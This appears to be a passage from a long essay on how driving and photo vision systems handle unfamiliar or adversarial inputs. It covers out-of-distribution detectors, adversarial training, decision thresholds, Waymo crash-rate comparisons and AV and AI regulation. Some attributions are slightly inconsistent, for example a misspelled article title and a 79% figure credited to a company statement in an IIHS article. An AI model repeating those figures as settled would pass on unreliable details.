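*FindMeIfYouCan* trained detectors on road scenes from the BDD100K dataset, then tested them on everyday photographs of objects outside the training classes. With Mahalanobis distance, the detector RT-DETR reached an AUROC of 99.1% on one set of photographs and 99.7% on another. But it located and flagged only 25.0% of the labelled unknown objects in the first set and 14.9% in the second. These were among the best results for the road-trained detectors.

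The test used everyday photographs instead of unusual roads, and the labels don't cover every object. The main lesson should still apply to cars, because the high AUROC doesn't count objects the detector failed to box. The paper also reports that detectors box unknown objects more readily when the objects resemble familiar ones, but then tend to give them a familiar label. For example, a detector is more likely to box a zebra and label it a horse than to box an object unlike anything familiar.

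*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* addresses the missing boxes by training the detector to find unknown objects. The researchers asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, such as household items and animals, and used an image generator to add them to street photographs. They then retrained the detector with one extra class for all of these objects. The table compares this detector with one trained only on the familiar classes. For the latter, any box on an unknown object counts as a find, whatever its label.

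| Test set | Unknown objects | Found by the ordinary detector | Its false positives | Found after training on painted objects | False positives after that training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 25% | 144 | 85% | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 61% | 6,772 | 57% | 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 29% | 3,932 | 65% | 2,565 |

This is a large improvement, and average precision on familiar objects fell only from 42.2% to 40.6%. But about half of the detector's reports of unknown objects on RoadObstacle and about two-thirds on LostAndFound were wrong, so a car that braked hard for every report would be dangerous.

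The method also depends on the painted objects resembling the real ones. Its best average precision on the public benchmark was 57.6% for RoadObstacle but only 29.4% for RoadAnomaly. The best earlier method scored 48.5% and 22.7%. These figures average over several rules for how closely a box must fit, most of them stricter than the usual one. RoadAnomaly uses web pictures taken from many viewpoints, some showing flocks of sheep, whereas the training pictures had at most three painted objects each.

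Another approach scores every pixel for unfamiliarity instead of using bounding boxes. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains such a system by pasting cut-out objects into street scenes, and tests it on animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. The pixels of an unknown object always get scores, though these can still be too low to flag the object.

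### Training on attacks

Instead of flagging adversarial inputs, engineers can try to make the network classify them correctly. In adversarial training, a computer searches for the small change to each training picture that most increases the loss, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture. In symbols, training minimises

average of the largest loss(x + δ, correct label), with δ no larger than ε

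where x is the picture, δ is the change and ε is the largest change allowed.

Krumpl and colleagues included networks trained in this way. The comparison network, trained without an attack, had an ordinary accuracy of 75.9%. Ordinary accuracy fell to 73.8% when the training attack could change each pixel by at most half a step on the 0 to 255 scale, and to 54.6% when it could change each pixel by up to eight steps. The theory of Ilyas and colleagues could explain this drop. If some fragile patterns help to predict the label, a network that learns to avoid them loses useful information.

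The networks that lost more accuracy also tended to be worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures, so adversarial training doesn't replace a familiarity score and may weaken it. This training would probably also give limited protection against the stickers on stop signs, because it covers tiny changes across the whole picture, while stickers make large changes to a small area. Engineers could train on stickers instead, but attackers might then use a different kind of pattern.

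### Evidence from outside the image

A car can also check the camera's output against other sensors, a map and earlier frames, which could expose an error even when the image looks familiar. The benefits described here are reasoned expectations, except where a test is mentioned.

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 0.1% of obstacles in clear weather and 50% in dense fog, and that 1% of driving is in such fog. Each then misses about 0.6% overall. If their errors are independent within each kind of weather, both will miss the same obstacle about once in 400 times, almost always in fog. Multiplying the two overall rates gives once in 28,000, which is far too low because fog impairs both sensors at once. Radar would complement the camera better in fog, for the reasons given in the section on glare and fog.

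The car also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. If the camera detects a pedestrian in an image projected onto the road, but a depth sensor finds only flat tarmac, slowing gently while collecting more frames may be better than ignoring the detection or braking hard.

Maps are probably more useful against hidden signs than false ones, since a sign missing from the map may be a real temporary one. If the map lists a stop sign that the camera doesn't detect, the car can stop anyway, so stickers on the sign would no longer be enough to make it drive through. However, the car would occasionally stop needlessly where the authorities have removed a sign.

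Changes in how a system classifies an object over time can indicate uncertainty that isn't apparent in a single frame. In Tempe, Uber's software had already changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg twice with 4.2 seconds left before the impact. A rule that treated repeated changes as a sign of an unfamiliar object could have slowed the car while it still had room to stop, but it would also have slowed the car for many harmless objects.

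A rule that ignores signs visible for less than a second would have rejected the half-second stop sign in the McDonald's advertisement. It wouldn't help with a poster, which looks the same in every frame. The spatial memorization found in production cars preserves a detection without checking it.

### How the methods would handle the earlier cases

The table gives the likely result of each check. Researchers have tested familiarity scores and extra classes on unknown road objects, but the entries for these particular cases are predictions rather than test results.

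| Case | Familiarity score | Other sensors | Map | Consistency over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a shirt | Probably accepts it | Little help | Flags it, but also flags workers' signs | Little help |
| Stop sign on a billboard | Probably accepts it | Could show that it is part of a panel | Flags it | Little help |
| Stickers that hide a stop sign | Uncertain | Could detect the metal plate but not its message | Supplies the missing sign | Helps if any frame is correct |
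| Mattress on the road, never labelled | Could flag it if it gets a box | Likely to detect an obstacle | No help | Little help |
| Pedestrian with a bicycle in Tempe | Uncertain | Had already detected her | No help | Flags the changing class |
| Lorry in dense fog | Unreliable | Radar helps | No help | Helps if the car detected it earlier |
| Snack bag reported as a gun | Probably accepts it | None at the school | No help | Helps if later frames show the bag clearly |

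A stop sign printed on a shirt is hard for these methods to detect because its pattern is familiar, and scoring the whole scene for unfamiliarity might flag road workers too. The methods are better suited to the mattress, because its shape and texture may be unlike anything in the labelled classes.

Whether a softmax threshold catches an error caused by stickers depends on how strongly they mislead the network. In the closest case that Eykholt's team reported, the wrong label had a score of only 0.37, so a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged it. An attacker who knew about the threshold could search for a pattern that fools the classifier and also scores above the threshold.

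Fog causes problems for both the object detector and the method that flags unfamiliar inputs, because they use the same image. Krumpl and colleagues found that methods' results varied especially widely on artificial pictures meant to imitate problems such as sensor failures, although a nearly uniform grey picture might seem easy to recognise as abnormal. In some benchmarks, accepting degraded images is scored as correct. The "full-spectrum" test in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, for example, counts distorted pictures of familiar classes as familiar. This makes sense for a photo app that can still recognise a dog in mist, but less sense for a car, because a familiar lorry may be too faint to detect reliably.

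Flagging unfamiliar pictures in a photo app could also treat people unequally. If Google's training images included too few Black people, a distance score might have flagged Jacky Alciné's pictures and prevented the insulting label. But it would probably also have flagged other pictures of Black people more often than pictures of white people, and left more of them without useful labels. Google would have to compare how often the app withheld correct labels and prevented wrong ones for each group.

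## Deciding whether a vision system is safe to deploy

A photo app that withholds a correct label slightly annoys its user, while a racist label can do serious harm. Similarly, a car's vision system can make the car stop for nothing or let it hit something. No detector avoids both errors, so the carmaker has to decide how many needless stops to accept to prevent one missed hazard.

### Acting on a doubtful detection

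The rule for blurring faces also works for stopping a car. Let p be the chance that the thing it has detected is a real hazard, and let C_needless and C_missed be the costs of stopping for nothing and of missing a hazard. Stopping is better when

p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_needless

and solving for p gives

p > C_needless ÷ (C_needless + C_missed)

Suppose a missed hazard does 100 times as much harm as a needless stop on a quiet street. The car should stop whenever the chance of a hazard is above 1/101, or about 1%. A car that estimated only a 2% chance that Jason Carr was a road worker would be right to stop for his shirt. On a fast road, a sudden stop may cause a rear-end crash. If a needless stop there does a fifth as much harm as a missed hazard, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%.

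Cars can also slow down, which changes the answer. Here is an invented set of costs for the fast road:

| Action | Cost if the hazard is real | Cost if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 100 | 0 |
| Slow down | 40 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 20 |

With these losses, the car should drive on if the chance of a hazard is below about 3%, slow down if it is between 3% and 31%, and stop if it is higher. But slowing down only helps if it makes the hazard less dangerous or gives the car time to learn more about it. This is a problem for Waymo's policy of slowing for floods, because if the loss from entering deep water slowly is 95 instead of 40, slowing down is never the best of the three options.

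For a photo label, the cautious action is to show nothing. If showing a racist insult is 10,000 times as harmful as hiding a correct label, the app should hide the label when the chance of error is above about 0.01%. Few classifiers could be shown to be that reliable on a single photograph, which is a reason to block such a label altogether, as Google did.

The rule requires a true probability, but a detector gives only a score. Engineers can use test images to convert scores to probabilities. They might find, for example, that boxes with a score of 0.02 contain a real lorry 0.5% of the time, so a car using the 1% threshold would ignore them. In fog, though, real lorries get lower scores, and perhaps a tenth of boxes scoring 0.02 contain one. The conversion is then wrong by a factor of 20, and the car drives on when it should stop.

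How much each error matters is also a judgement, partly about other people's safety. Needless stops mostly harm passengers, but pedestrians bear most of the harm when the system misses them, so a company that listens only to its passengers will set the threshold for stopping too high.

### What a clean record proves

A sensible threshold doesn't guarantee that dangerous failures are rare enough, and testing for rare failures takes a very long time. If a system fails in a share f of independent trials, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, makes this chance 5%:

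(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/n

A car that passes 300 staged tests in fog could therefore still fail about 1% of the time in those conditions.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, apply this argument to road deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of just putting a limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries before release.

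The required mileage no longer sounds impossible, since Waymo's published city totals add up to 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Although the Waymo didn't cause it, the death has to be counted because the human figure includes deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the same demonstration would take about 435 million miles.

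Adding up all these miles also assumes that the same system drove them in the same conditions. Waymo changes its software often, and its August 2025 release introduced the fault that made cars drive past school buses. Strictly, only the miles driven since the last update test the current version.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total for four metropolitan areas as 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the cars drove about 15 million miles a month there in the next half-year. If Waymo replaced a version after a month without a death, that version's record could show only that it causes fewer than one death per 5 million miles, a limit about 18 times the human rate.

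Miles driven before a software update should still count for something, because most of the software presumably stays the same. But the mileage alone doesn't show how much they should count. A change to one city's maps is less reason to discount them than a new method for predicting what other drivers will do. It is also unclear how much the existing miles should count in a new city, where road signs, weather and driving habits may differ.

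Less severe crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so they can reveal a difference much sooner.

### Waymo's crashes and those of human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat and compares 11 types of crash with human rates calculated from state mileage figures and police reports. Waymo had 79% fewer injury crashes, according to the company's statement in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions.

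The two sets of reports are hard to compare because human drivers often don't report minor crashes, while Waymo had to report even light contact. Waymo's researchers dealt with this by adding an estimate of the unreported human crashes. That is reasonable, but it assumes that those crashes resemble the minor ones in Waymo's reports.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless and supervised test vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They judged that only 22% of the crashes would have been reported. Of those, 64 involved Waymos with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. They compared these with police-reported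 crashes in the same areas, leaving out freeways.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
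| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. The study is a preprint, and deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the result would be hard to attribute to judgement. The team counted 64 of 372 driverless Waymo crashes, including 39 "maybes", and would have had to count about 203 for the two rates to be equal.

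The mix of cities doesn't explain the result either. Waymo did most of its driving in Phoenix, while the human total covers other cities too, but weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there still gives a 67% reduction. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it had only two crashes there, too few to conclude much.

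Other differences could favour Waymo. Nearly half of its crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that it drove more on slow streets. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage data by speed limit to check this. About half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure, and the 81% reduction in injury crashes is a less direct measure of driving performance than the 68% reduction in all crashes.

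Nobody died in the Waymo crashes in the study, but this is weak evidence about deaths. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce an average of 1.1 fatal crashes, with a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo's own later figures are stronger evidence about serious injuries. Waymo claims 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse through June 2026. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies that about three occurred when it would expect 58.

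Critics also argue that human drivers are too low a standard, as in Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The human average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Waymos that beat this average would reduce crashes if they replaced average drivers, but they may not drive as well as a sober, attentive person.

Newer cars alone don't explain why Waymo has fewer injury claims than human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, its injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers overall and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, according to a study that *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises.

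All of this evidence concerns one company. Other operators don't publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. But a company's cars could have the same mix of crashes as human drivers and still crash twice as often.

### Rare failures inside a good average

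Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that the technology should be judged by millions of miles of data, not by "overreactions caused by a single viral video". He is right if the question is whether Waymos crash less overall.

A video can still reveal a fault too rare to show up in the crash rate. Suppose an unfamiliar scene occurs once in a million miles, a car always handles it badly, and one such error in 100 injures someone. The fault adds 0.01 injury crashes per million miles. That would raise Waymo's rate of 0.28 by less than 4%, which is far too little to notice in 50 million miles. But a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year would injure two people a year this way, and engineers might be able to prevent those injuries.

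Many of the failures described earlier wouldn't appear in a crash rate. A car that passes a stopped school bus, for example, usually hits nobody. Calculating the rate of such errors requires a different denominator, such as the number of times a Waymo has encountered a school bus with flashing lights.

The cyclist figure also deserves more attention than the headline, because a missed detection puts people outside vehicles most at risk. The figure is based on three crashes, which are compatible with a Waymo rate anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it. The data still provided little evidence that driverless cars protect people outside vehicles as well as they protect people inside them.

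### Rules for vehicles

ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, is the standard that best fits these failures. It covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as when a camera and its software are both working but miss a lorry in fog. It also covers foreseeable misuse. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a failed chip.

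The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers should make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably low. This is the closest any of these documents comes to requiring tests on unfamiliar inputs. But the standard has no fixed set of strange scenes that every car must handle, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It also leaves out cybersecurity threats, so it may not cover an attacker's stickers.

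In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve driving software before it goes on the road. Some states, including California, require permits. Federal regulators mostly act after the software is in use. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to notify NHTSA within five working days and then fix it, which is how the Waymo recalls came about.

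NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's. Since June 2025, its damage thresholds have been closer to those for police reports, which should spare researchers from sorting through hundreds of scrapes. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objects that the new version drops some earlier requirements and does little about companies that under-report. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* sought approval to collect the reports for three more years.

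The order requires companies to report crashes, but not incidents in which a car drives into a closed lane without hitting anything. It also doesn't require them to report mileage, so regulators often can't calculate a crash rate.

The United States may adopt stricter rules for driverless vehicles. In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of these vehicles interfering with emergency workers, including failures to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones. According to Claims Journal, such incidents prompted the government to start work on new safety requirements. A test for cones and flares would be useful, but it would make those scenes familiar without testing how a car handles other unfamiliar ones.

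#### The UN regulation

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules cover systems that let a person stop watching the road, at least in some conditions. Manufacturers must show that their systems are at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That is a higher standard than the average driver in the Waymo comparisons, because the average includes people who drive drunk or while on the phone.

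The manufacturer makes its argument in a safety case, a structured document that supports each safety claim with evidence. It must also have a safety management system and monitor its vehicles once they are in use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative explained that the rules rely on these requirements more than on strict test methods and pass marks.

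For unfamiliar inputs, a safety case has an advantage over a fixed test because it can discuss any hazard, whereas engineers can train a system for a fixed test. But someone has to think of the hazard first. Assessors run their own confirmatory tests, some of them in simulation, and the regulation allows a test with a stop sign on a T-shirt but doesn't require one. When choosing scenarios, assessors may consider the manufacturer's description of the system and its safety claims, according to an explanation that the European Commission proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). An assessor who relied heavily on those would mostly check situations that the manufacturer had already considered.

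In December 2026 the regulation was not yet in force. Under a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object. The draft becomes UN Regulation No. 185 at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. It falls under a 1958 agreement that the United States, Canada and China haven't joined, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. The forum adopted the same rules under a second agreement that includes the three countries, but the American version would still have to go through US rulemaking before it bound a company such as Waymo.

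The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles include performance requirements and tests. They also call for documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk to the vehicle's occupants or other road users, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

Driver-assistance systems come under a separate UN regulation, also on EUR-Lex, which describes them as able to "detect and respond to common scenarios". The driver has to handle the uncommon ones, even when the system gives no sign that anything is wrong.

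### Rules for consumer products

The EU's AI Act sets accuracy and robustness requirements only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings. Their makers also have to state the accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, guard against adversarial inputs. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or specify unfamiliar images to test on.

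These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028.

These rules wouldn't cover most of the consumer products in the earlier sections anyway. An ordinary photo app isn't high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't have required Google to test its labels on more pictures of Black people. A system that searches for faces in a crowd is generally high-risk, but a phone that checks whether its owner is holding it isn't. A gun detector in a European school might count as high-risk if its maker intended it to dispatch police, since the list includes systems that dispatch emergency services.

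The EU AI Act has little direct effect on cars, because Article 2 exempts vehicles covered by EU type-approval law from most of the Act's requirements, including Article 15. Instead, the European Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

The EU's new product liability directive lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. A maker can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, or for failing to supply an update that safety requires. An update introduced the school-bus fault, for example, but that happened in the United States, where the directive doesn't apply.

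A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, which for a car surely includes driving in fog and low sun. A maker may be able to defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to show for failures in fog, but it might be easier for a kind of error that no researcher had described.

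The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. If an app labels someone with a racist insult, that person would usually get no compensation under the directive unless the insult caused a medically recognised psychological condition.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive doesn't require any test before sale, but it weakens a company's position in court if tests are missing. If an injured person has a plausible claim, a judge can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the system's test results in fog. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.
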